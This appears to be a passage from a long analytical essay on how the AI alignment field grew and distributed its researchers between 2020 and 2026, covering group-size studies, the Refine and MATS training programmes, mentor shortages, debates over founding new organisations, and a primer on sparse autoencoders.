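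In a literature the size of alignment's, the greater risk may be that good papers go unnoticed. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) reports simulations in which each author can read and cite only a limited number of papers. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the correlation between a paper's quality and its citations fell from 0.95 to 0.74. Turnover among the cited papers rose by 26 per cent, the opposite of what Chu and Evans found in large fields. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that funders shouldn't treat citations as a good measure of which young agendas deserve more staff.

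### How small a group can be

If very small groups do poor work, there is a limit to how thinly a field can spread its people. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, looked for such a limit in the results of the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded research at British universities. They converted each group's grades into a quality score per head and plotted it against group size.

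In most subjects, quality rose with group size up to a point, then levelled off or rose more slowly. Kenna and Berche thought this was because people benefit from talking to colleagues but can keep up with only so many. They called the turning point, *N*c, the upper critical mass. The lower critical mass is half of *N*c, and above it a new recruit does more good in the smaller group than in a large one. If quality per head is *a* + *bN* in a group of *N* people, the group's total output is *aN* + *bN*², and a recruit adds about *a* + 2*bN*. In a large group, where quality has levelled off at the turning point, a recruit adds *a* + *bN*c. The two are equal when *N* is half of *N*c.

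| Subject | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 6 | 12–13 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9–10 | 19 |
| Biology | 10 | 21 |
| Physics | 13 | 25 |
| Medical sciences | 20 | 41 |
| Computer science (three estimates) | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Computer science has three estimates because three turning points fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche took this as a sign that the subject combines several kinds of work. They left out engineering because they found no clear pattern there.

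They described groups below the lower figure as vulnerable, but they derived that figure from the group size at which a recruit adds most, not from records of groups that closed. The causal claim is also open to doubt, because good groups attract money and grow. In *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010), Kenna and Berche replied that if success were the main cause of size, quality would keep rising with size instead of levelling off at about half the maximum score. Success could still explain much of the rise among the smaller groups. A follow-up, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several citation-based analyses found no critical mass.

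Whether five people are enough for an agenda depends on the kind of work. Five is more than enough by the standard of pure mathematics, which fits MIRI's early theoretical research and the three-person learning-theoretic agenda. It is slightly too few by the standard of applied mathematics. Experiments on large models are probably better compared with the two higher figures for computer science, and five people would be less than a third of the smaller one. A funder who accepted these figures would usually add people to a promising five-person experimental agenda before opening another like it. Beyond the upper critical mass, the argument for adding people to the same group largely disappears, because quality per person has stopped rising.

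The comparison is loose because a "group" in this data means everyone a university submitted in one subject. A physics group of 25 might include people working on a dozen unrelated problems who share seminars, equipment and advice. Five people working on an agenda inside a large institute may therefore have all the colleagues they need. The figures apply more directly to organisations that work alone, and 39 of the 69 organisations on McAleese's list have five or fewer full-time equivalents. Small organisations that share an office might benefit from one another as colleagues in a university group do, but the British data can't show whether they do.

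## 2020 to 2022: new organisations and a deliberate attempt to create new agendas

Between 2020 and 2022, the alignment field grew from roughly 100 full-time researchers to about 300, by Stephen McAleese's estimate, and attracted far more money than before. Several well-known researchers left their employers to start organisations, and some of these organisations pursued new agendas. In 2022, a small programme called Refine trained newcomers to invent their own agendas.

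### New laboratories and new money

In 2021, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a company that builds large language models and studies how to make them safe. Paul Christiano left OpenAI the same year and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that began with theoretical research. Buck Shlegeris and others started Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that ran experiments on language models. Conjecture, a company with its own alignment researchers, began work in London in early 2022.

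At first, Anthropic mostly extended existing research. Olah had already been reverse-engineering neural networks at OpenAI, and the new company could give that work more staff and its own large models to study. ARC started a new line of research. Its first major report, in December 2021, described a hypothetical thief who steals a diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the security camera. The AI system guarding the vault may have information about the theft, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report that information instead of what the person would believe.

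Redwood's first large project tried to make a model extremely reliable at one narrow task. Its researchers trained a classifier to reject passages of fiction in which somebody gets hurt, searched for violent passages it missed, and retrained it on those. A critic posting as Dan H called the project's failure unsurprising, and noted that Meta and other researchers had worked on similar methods for text before Redwood did. An agenda can therefore be new to alignment and still repeat work done elsewhere in machine learning. Redwood continued after the project, and Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt later developed AI control there, a more influential agenda that a funder would have missed by judging Redwood only on its first.

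Most of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from FTX. That round was 14 times the size of Open Philanthropy's five large grants of 2016 and 2017 combined, though much of it went into building models. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried had also launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million to more than 250 projects on AI, pandemics and other subjects. It also gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets for making grants, so that it could support unfamiliar projects its small staff had no time to study. For a few months, new alignment agendas probably lacked leaders more often than money.

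FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably not honour many of its commitments. Ajeya Cotra started making technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy that month. In a reply to Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), she explained that she spent her first few months evaluating applicants affected by the collapse, most of them academics. New agendas therefore lost some of their funding and the attention of one of the few people able to assess them.

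### The case for many more approaches

Adam Shimi led Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how research on hard problems makes progress. In July 2022 he argued that alignment needed many more conceptual approaches, which try to work out what the problem is and what sort of thing could solve it. He thought no existing approach looked like a full solution, especially if powerful AI arrived soon.

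That premise isn't enough by itself. In the allocation model based on Kitcher's curve, lowering every agenda's chance of success by the same proportion doesn't change the best number of agendas. Shimi also needed a reason to think that untried ideas would be worth taking researchers away from existing ones.

Shimi drew on the history of science to argue that the evidence needed to solve a hard problem is usually scattered, and that each way of looking at the problem reveals only some of it. An approach that fails as a whole can still uncover something that others build on, which he called a productive mistake. This makes agendas complementary, as the four claims in UK AISI's plan for debate are, except that the planners there can list the parts they need. If Shimi is right, nobody can list them yet for the wider problem, so the field has reason to keep opening agendas even though it wants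 a single solution in the end. Others thought the known approaches would cover the problem if researchers combined them well, in which case the extra people should have worked on combining them.

Almost every training programme for new conceptual researchers relied on established ones as mentors. Shimi's last argument was that newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their skills. John Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist, for example, and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist. Someone who learns the subject from either of them will find it hard to see the problem a third way. Shimi compared MATS, the largest such programme, to an accelerated PhD, because it trained people for agendas that already existed.

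People who tried to start alone had other difficulties. Many believed they first had to read the whole literature or master machine learning, which Shimi thought unnecessary. They also got almost no feedback, since the main way to get it was to ask other researchers, and newcomers didn't know any.

### Refine

Refine was Shimi's attempt to fix this. Conjecture hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds many independent researchers, paid for it. From August to October 2022, five people received a stipend, housing and travel to work on their own ideas, first in France and then in London. They were Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

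Participants spent the first two weeks reading about and debating the history of science and what makes alignment hard. In the other ten, each proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, useful parts and failings with Shimi, the only mentor. They then worked on the questions the discussion had raised or, if the idea did not seem worth pursuing, wrote up what they had learned and began another. Shimi called himself a generalist who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach, and he hoped to pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist would. Relying on him also saved time for established researchers, five of whom had agreed to evaluate at least some of the results.

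The aim was to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reported how the five stood a few weeks after the end:

- two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches;
- one was still developing an idea;
- one had found a neglected way to help the field grow;
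- one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5, but he was pleased with much else. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. Several established researchers thought the participants now understood the problem deeply, though some feedback was negative. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

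Shimi blamed the result on three parts of the design, including recruitment and selection. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he was not going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He had also selected too loosely. To work independently straight after three months, participants had to want to start at once, cope with the insecurity, generate ideas and change their minds when wrong. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

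The programme had spent much of its time on two of Shimi's own ideas about alignment and research. He now thought it should have started with exercises in explaining how a piece of research would reduce risk, challenges to participants' existing views of the problem, and a brief overview of current work. Because participants lacked this grounding, he had to spend effort translating their ideas into a form that applied to alignment.

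These remedies partly conflict with the original argument. A tour of current work would teach newcomers some of the assumptions that Refine was supposed to protect them from, and a programme built around one person's ideas would still expose them to a mentor's influence. Newcomers probably have to learn some of the field's assumptions before they can tell which ones to reject.

By November 2022 Shimi also doubted the goal of creating new researchers. He wrote that it postpones the hard question of what would solve alignment and leaves it to them. That might be sensible if there were decades to spare, or if he had no plan of his own. But his team at Conjecture was working on that question, which almost nobody else was studying, and he thought other people ran training programmes better than he did. Conjecture planned no second cohort. His doubt was partly about the best use of his own time,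 so a funder with no research plan has much less reason to stop supporting new researchers.

### How much one cohort can show

Five people are too few to estimate how often such a programme succeeds. If each participant independently has a chance *p* of founding a radically different agenda, the chance that none of the five founds one is (1 − *p*)^5.

| Chance per participant | Chance that five produce none | Participants needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
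|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

The result is strong evidence only against the idea that such a programme usually works. It is consistent with a success rate of 5 or 10 per cent, which might still be worth funding. At 10 per cent, a funder could expect one new agenda for every two cohorts of five. Nobody ran a second cohort, and a funder would need about six to tell a 10 per cent success rate from zero with any confidence.

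Refine was also at a disadvantage because it allowed only three months plus a few weeks, while Christiano thought about alignment for years before his work on amplification had a clear form. Some researchers thought the target too harsh for this reason. They expected even a good programme to produce mostly variations on existing approaches, and thought it fairer to ask whether participants were on the way to something new. But Shimi, who designed, taught and marked the programme himself, gave it zero even though he had every reason to be generous.

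Refine had no comparison group either, so nobody knows what its five participants would have done without it, or whether they would have had more original ideas under a specialist mentor.

### Recruiting from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began its fellowships the same year, looking for new ideas outside the field. It recruited people with graduate-level research experience in fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, and paired them with experienced alignment researchers for three months. An evolutionary biologist or an economist would bring methods that alignment lacked, and the mentor would help apply them to alignment.

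Refine relied on participants' originality and tried to limit established researchers' influence. PIBBSS accepted that influence but recruited people who already knew another subject well. Its fellows were probably less likely than Refine's participants to reject the field's whole picture of alignment, but more likely to produce work existing researchers could use. Shimi admired the variety of PIBBSS's first cohort but noted that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

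PIBBSS lasted and gave people more time, though it didn't publish a score comparable to Refine's zero. In January 2024 it added an affiliate programme to support longer research, according to its *Retrospective* on that year. By 2026 it had been renamed Principles of Intelligence and was also offering two-year postdoctoral positions with a mathematics institute in Toronto. *AFFINE*, a seminar first held in 2026, had the same aim as Refine, to find new ways to frame the problem, but its participants taught one another as well as learning from mentors.

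### More organisations without more agendas

Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wanted more organisations for a different reason. He thought the field was wasting talent. He guessed from his own hiring round and others' rejections that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable applicants as places. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure was for people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He admitted he had no solid method, and employers can't easily judge from applications how many applicants would do good independent research.

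He also worried about the scale of the problem. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000, while he put full-time alignment staff at 100 to 500. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he doubted existing organisations could manage. McAleese's estimates imply that the field only doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, tenfold growth would take about ten years.

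Hobbhahn thought a new organisation did not need a new agenda. It could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas later. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 each for about a year. If a group failed, little would be lost, because its members would have learned something and could join another organisation. At first, this plan would produce more work on existing agendas, spread across more organisations. New agendas would follow if the founders grew into research leads.

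One objection was that copying existing work steers people towards the agendas that already have the most attention. It also leaves out a third possibility, paying people to think about the problem until they have a new approach, as Refine had tried to do. Hobbhahn's plan at least gives people useful work in the meantime, and replication is valuable in a field where few teams check one another's experiments.

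Funders were less convinced that failed organisations would do little harm. Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that she was the only person there working mainly on technical grants. Funding new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often brought complications that funding academics did not. She therefore required more of someone starting an organisation than of the same person applying to do a PhD. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that even if the donations it received doubled, the fund would probably put independent researchers and existing grantees ahead of most new organisations.

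Other readers disagreed about where the extra people should go. One had thought that expanding existing organisations was obviously better, until several of them explained that large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that a scandal in one team damages the others. Another preferred semi-separate groups inside established organisations, which could stop the groups from leaking dangerous findings. A third pointed to universities, which produce about three-quarters of AI publications but had only a few alignment groups. An experienced machine-learning engineer wrote that alignment teams had been rejecting him for a year and a half, and offered to start an organisation around his own agenda. He later added that the post had led him to a good job. His case supports Hobbhahn's claim about wasted talent, although he found work through an introduction rather than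 a new organisation.

### Refine's participants by 2026

Within about a year of Refine's end, two of its five participants had helped to start alignment organisations. Leake founded Orthogonal, whose main proposal was to specify mathematically a goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then design an AI to pursue it. One candidate, QACI, defined the goal through the answers a person would have given to questions in a hypothetical past. The proposal was unusual, but it belonged to the agent foundations tradition. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the organisation largely shared MIRI's view of the risk. This fits Shimi's judgement that his participants' ideas were not radically different.

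Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, which started in October 2023. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. The team hoped to detect when a model acquires new internal structure during training, and eventually to catch dangerous changes. The agenda was new by most standards. Timaeus credits it to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and it was not a product of Refine.

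Timaeus doesn't fit Shimi's theory of mentors well, because its director, Jesse Hoogland, trained at MATS under Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. Hubinger advised Timaeus and was one of the main people behind its first grant, so an established mentor helped a trainee leave for a new agenda. The idea came from a senior academic in another subject, the kind of source PIBBSS was looking for. One example isn't enough to show that this is the best way to start an agenda, but Timaeus got further than anything that came directly out of Refine. It began with four people and about $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year.

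The other three are harder to connect to a new agenda. In 2024, Linsefors was helping to run AI Safety Camp, which organises part-time research projects. During Refine, Chin wrote about treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem, and Bricman wrote about testing alignment proposals against a set of risk scenarios (Ruby and Bagiński, *Refine*).

Gietelink Oldenziel also later helped others enter the field. In 2024 he and Nora Ammann announced ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. Two years later an organisation of the same name was running a month of teaching followed by a three-month fellowship, which had grown out of a joint residency with PIBBSS. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, the organisation selects students for their ability in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, and mentors supervise the fellows' research.

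In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus staff joined researchers from UK AISI to found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to pursue several theoretical agendas at once. Its founders don't think any one of them is very likely to succeed, but hope that partial results from one will fill gaps in another. Shimi had made much the same argument for variety in 2022, but Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than train newcomers.

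## 2021 to 2026: training programmes and the limited supply of mentors

Resolution wants to hire experienced researchers, and many in alignment now start in a fellowship, which pays newcomers to do research for a few months under a mentor. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit programme that began in late 2021.

Applicants to MATS choose among *streams*, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Fellows usually spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project in Berkeley or London. Each fellow in the summer 2027 cohort will get a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. Some fellows stay with their mentors for another six months or more.

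MATS had 60 fellows in the research phase of its summer 2023 programme. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the programme's largest up to then. MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026, so it now runs three a year.

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, or 5.7 per cent. Entry had not necessarily become easier, because the 4.3 per cent is a share of all applicants, including those who never finished applying. About 7 per cent of those who completed every stage in 2025 got in, which is probably the fairer comparison.

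MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Earlier in the year, it put the share at about 80 per cent and said that around 10 per cent had co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. It had trained 446 fellows by then, which implies roughly 45 co-founders.

These figures don't show how much difference the programme made, because MATS picks the strongest applicants and hasn't published a comparison with the people it turned down. Kidd, who helps run MATS, has described its aim as speeding up people's entry into the field more than converting them to it. He thinks researchers take a long time to train, partly because much of what they need to learn is hard to write down and has to come from a mentor.

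### How MATS chooses its mentors

According to Daniel Filan of MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25, and together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. Twelve advisers from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers scored the applicants out of ten, concentrating on subjects they knew. MATS generally took people who averaged 7 or more, and some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

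Evaluations, oversight and control had a larger share of the mentors than of the applicants, while interpretability had a smaller share. Fellows can only join streams that MATS has approved, so a dozen advisers helped decide which agendas would get new people. The advisers' influence has probably grown since then, because MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026.

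### How many mentors the fellowships need

MATS is one of more than 20 research fellowships behind the forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026. The number of mentors they need is

*fellows per year ÷ (fellows per mentor × cohorts per year)*

If each mentor takes three fellows in each of two cohorts, the fellowships need roughly 330 to 420 mentors. That is 55 to 69 per cent of the 604 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

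| Fellows per mentor | Mentors needed, two cohorts a year | Mentors needed, three cohorts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 830–1,040 | 560–690 |
| 2 | 500–625 | 330–420 |
| 3 | 330–420 | 220–280 |

Three fellows per mentor looks high by MATS's standards. People who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 wanted an average of 2.6 fellows each, and the summer 2026 cohort had 1.2 fellows per mentor. Some of those mentors shared a stream, which lowers the ratio but doesn't mean that each mentor did less. Adding a third cohort helps only if mentors take part in all three, which at MATS would mean supervising fellows for about 34 weeks a year.

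The fellowships may need fewer full-time mentors than the table implies. Some fellows work on policy, and others are part-time. SPAR, a remote programme that pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one round in 2025. Anyone who does SPAR and then MATS in the same year counts twice, and one researcher can mentor for several programmes.

Willing mentors are also easier to find than the phrase "mentor shortage" suggests. In the programme's early days, a MATS organiser said that only about 15 people could mentor. By 2026 MATS had 100 mentors in a single cohort and was turning many others away. The November 2025 version of *AI safety undervalues founders* said mentor applications were growing 1.5-fold a year. Kidd later raised that estimate to 2.2-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in applications from fellows. MATS lacks mentors whom its advisers rate highly, and in winter 2024–25 it also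 lacked places for the fellows they wanted. Kidd still thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

Programmes can stretch the supply of mentors by giving part of a mentor's job to a research manager, who helps fellows plan their work and keep it moving. MATS offered an early form of this in summer 2023, and 49 of the 60 fellows used it, for an average of 3.4 hours each. Fellows valued the help at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few people seem to have got most of the benefit. A research manager needn't be an outstanding researcher, and so may not be able to judge whether a new idea is worth pursuing. Research managers are therefore better able to help mentors take more fellows than to help the field open more agendas.

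### How the supply of leads limits the number of agendas

People in the field often divide researchers into leads, who plan the work, and contributors, who carry it out. A shortage of leads limits how many agendas can run in parallel, while a shortage of contributors mostly slows each agenda down because fewer of its experiments can run at the same time.

MATS divides people slightly differently. *Connectors* create new lines of research, *Iterators* run experiments quickly on established agendas, and *Amplifiers* manage projects and support others. According to MATS, most organisations began with one Connector who had a new agenda, and everyone else iterated on it.

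A simple model shows how far training can raise the number of leads. Suppose every lead supervises *m* fellows a year, and a share *f* of the fellows become leads *T* years later. This year's new leads then come from the fellows whom the leads of *T* years ago were supervising. If the number of leads grows by a constant factor *g* each year,

*g*^(*T* − 1) × (*g* − 1) = *m* × *f*

With six fellows per lead each year, as in the calculation above, the model gives these growth rates.

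| Share of fellows who become leads | Annual growth in leads if it takes 2 years | If it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 2% | 11% | 9% |
| 5% | 24% | 18% |
| 10% | 42% | 28% |

Every agenda needs at least one lead, so in the long run the number of agendas can't grow faster than the number of leads. On McAleese's curve, headcount grows by 21 per cent a year. If 5 per cent of fellows become leads after four years, the number of agendas can grow almost as fast as headcount, with *a* at about 0.9. If only 2 per cent do, *a* can't stay above about 0.5, however many good ideas there are. If 10 per cent do, the supply of leads no longer limits the number of agendas.

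The ratio of fellows to mentors matters as much as the share of fellows who become leads. If mentors take an average of 1.2 fellows each in each of two cohorts, a 5 per cent share produces the growth shown in the 2 per cent row. A funder who wants two leads on every agenda, so that one departure can't end an agenda, as one did at MIRI, can support only half as many agendas at a time.

In the model, every lead mentors, no lead leaves, and people become leads only through fellowships. But some leads never take fellows, and some people become leads through a PhD, a promotion or a career in another subject, as Daniel Murfet did. These errors partly offset one another, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

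The share is also a guess. MATS reports that mentors in its winter 2023–24 cohort thought 16 per cent of the fellows they evaluated could found a new AI safety organisation within a year. By 2026, about 10 per cent of all alumni had co-founded one. Some of those organisations work on existing agendas and some don't do research, though other alumni may lead agendas inside large organisations without founding anything. MATS is also more selective than most fellowships, so 10 per cent is probably too high for the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows as a whole.

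Better selection might raise the share, but it's hard to tell from an application who will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the same people. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. Predicting who will be able to lead an agenda several years later must be harder.

### What employers and recruiters reported in 2025 and 2026

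John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who described a shortage of senior people. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors before the work suffers, so organisations prefer applicants who need almost no supervision. The best evidence that somebody qualifies is a recommendation from a trusted researcher who has worked with them. This makes fellowships important for getting a job, but some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close guidance. A few large organisations had the capacity to take more people, but internal rules prevented them from hiring.

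Employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experimental work. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. If AI replaces much of the junior work, an agenda will need fewer people but will still need a lead, so headcount will become a poor guide to how many agendas the field can support.

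Teichman reported impressions from his interviews, not counts. He hadn't systematically checked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, though he thought it had been broadly right.

In late April 2026, someone who works on growing the field reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and reached much the same conclusion. The fellowships supply plenty of young researchers but too few senior researchers are available to mentor them, and research managers are particularly hard to find. The review relied partly on Teichman's interviews, so it isn't fully independent. It also found that grantmakers are in short supply and that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests some programmes run out of applicants they consider good enough before they run out of mentors.

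The same month, the organisers of a new residency for generalists (people who run projects, recruit staff or manage organisations) made a stronger claim. They thought the field was getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10 per cent of research talent. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attracted five at most.

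The organisers had a programme to promote, and their evidence is weaker than their claim. A long queue for research jobs shows that organisations can't absorb the applicants, but it doesn't show that the applicants would achieve little if someone could supervise them. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate. Someone who is good but not exceptional may well add more by managing projects, which frees a lead's time, than by applying for a research job.

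Recruiting mid-career professionals should be quicker than waiting for fellows to gain experience. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who found entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law, consulting and similar work, so few would be ready to lead a technical agenda, but some could presumably manage one.

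### The argument over founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued for more founders partly on the basis of MATS's own figures. The number of researchers MATS had placed in the field was growing by only 25% a year, far more slowly than applications. At that rate the number would rise sixfold in eight years, but Kidd had growth of 10 to 100 times in mind. He blamed the field's culture, which gives researchers more status and often better pay than the people who build organisations.

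He disagreed that there were too few good ideas for so many people to work on. Besides control and interpretability, he listed scalable oversight, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from models) and several other agendas with room for more people. In case ideas did run short, he suggested contests and incubators like Refine. Organisations were already working on most of the agendas he listed, so his plan would at first expand existing agendas more than it added new ones.

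The sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He thought the quality of the typical MATS fellow had been falling for several cohorts, and that half the fellows couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that the second claim didn't match his experience. He also pointed out that MATS had become far more selective, and that mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and job placements had all improved.

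Habryka wasn't persuaded, because a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at looking like strong applicants, and a low acceptance rate may only mean that more of them are applying. He suspected that ratings had risen because newer mentors wanted machine-learning skill and little else. Kidd basically agreed but considered this an advantage, since most mentors wanted people who could run experiments, and many thought that fellows could learn strategy on the job.

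MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, from an analysis dated May 2026, doesn't clearly support either of them.

| Cohort | Average rating by mentors, out of 10 | Share of fellows rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

The average barely changed, although the last cohort has the highest figures. The data starts in 2024, so it can't be used to test Habryka's comparison with the earliest cohorts. Mentors rated fellows on their research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to it, but MATS (2026) found that mentors tended to score each person high or low on everything, so the ratings could easily miss a decline in strategic understanding. The same analysis undermines one of Kidd's arguments, because scores on the coding test helped predict who got in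 but not how well mentors rated them afterwards.

One commenter, a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones. If that is true of other cohorts, average quality is the wrong measure, because future leads probably come from the top of the range. A programme could become more reliable and still produce fewer of them.

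A commenter called Jeremy complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easy but useless ones. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, that both had plenty of support from PIBBSS, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. He thought both did important research, called the decision tough, and had offered to help them hire. Jeremy later described his original comment as too aggressive and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but he still didn't think deferring to a committee of experts excused its priorities.

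Two mentors are too few to show that MATS was narrowing. Kidd could also point to the advisers' disagreements with one another and to the mentors MATS accepts for diversity. But fellowships had clearly moved towards experiments. In a separate discussion, a reader counted two mentors in the latest MATS cohort who worked on the general principles of agency, compared with about six in an early cohort that had fewer mentors overall. In summer 2026, according to MATS, 107 of the 126 offers went to people who had applied to the empirical track, though applicants could apply to more than one track.

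Mentors who want original thinking may not get it. One MATS mentor in the thread found most projects at a recent poster session rather shallow, and pointed out that fellows' careers benefit from having something definite to show after three months. He had picked people for his next cohort who seemed happy to sit and think. A newcomer without a technical background had looked for a stream like that and found mostly mentors with specific hypotheses to test.

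Neel Nanda objected to encouraging inexperienced people to found organisations, because founders constantly have to make difficult judgements, usually without a mentor to defer to, and may not find out for a long time that they were wrong. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organisations were doomed, and he struggled to think of a successful safety organisation that had begun without an experienced co-founder. When somebody suggested Apollo Research as a counterexample, others replied that its chief operating officer had joined early with plenty of experience, though apparently not in AI safety.

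Kidd answered that people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it, and that a healthy field would have many small start-ups, most of which fail. He reminded Nanda that he had taken him on as a mentor when Nanda had published relatively little and had hardly mentored anyone. That risk succeeded, as Nanda had since become one of the field's most influential mentors, but taking a risk on a researcher learning to mentor is quite different from taking one on a newcomer founding a laboratory.

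Another critic thought that incubators and pitches to investors would produce "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The critic argued that people neglect problems they don't see, so asking them what is missing won't reveal those problems. Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized organisations were testing models for safety, and that more of them could specialise in different dangers. He also thought circulating a proposal could expose gaps.

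When pressed, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, and said his argument for less experienced founders applied mainly to training, advocacy and products. New research organisations therefore compete with the fellowships for the same scarce researchers. A mentor who leaves to start one may have less time for fellows when the field needs more leads.

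## 2023 to 2026: researchers gather in a few popular agendas

Most newcomers to alignment join an agenda that already has mentors, so growth tends to add people to the agendas that are already popular. Interpretability, the largest named category in McAleese's 2025 count, is the clearest example. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Much of their work went into a single tool, the sparse autoencoder.

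### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Studying them one at a time doesn't help much, because the same number may be high for several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model uses many more concepts than the list has numbers, and represents each one as a *direction*, a pattern across the whole list. Only a few concepts apply to any one word, so the model can add their patterns together without confusing them too often.

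A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this addition.

1. Its *encoder* turns the activation *x* into a much longer list of *latents*. For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation.
2. A threshold sets nearly all the latents to zero. In their experiments, between 80 and 320 remained active at a time.
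3. The *decoder* multiplies each active latent by a direction of its own and adds up the results. The total, *x̂*, should be close to *x*.
4. Training adjusts both halves of the network to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the latents). The first term measures the error in the reconstruction, the second discourages the network from using many latents, and *λ* sets the balance.
5. Researchers read the passages that activate a latent and try to name the concept it stands for.

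Researchers don't have to specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find, so it might reveal something about a model that no one had thought to test. In 2023, SAEs trained on small models learned latents for DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The work also suited a field full of newcomers. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in only about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and anyone who lowered the reconstruction error had a result to publish. At one point, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

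### Google DeepMind's test

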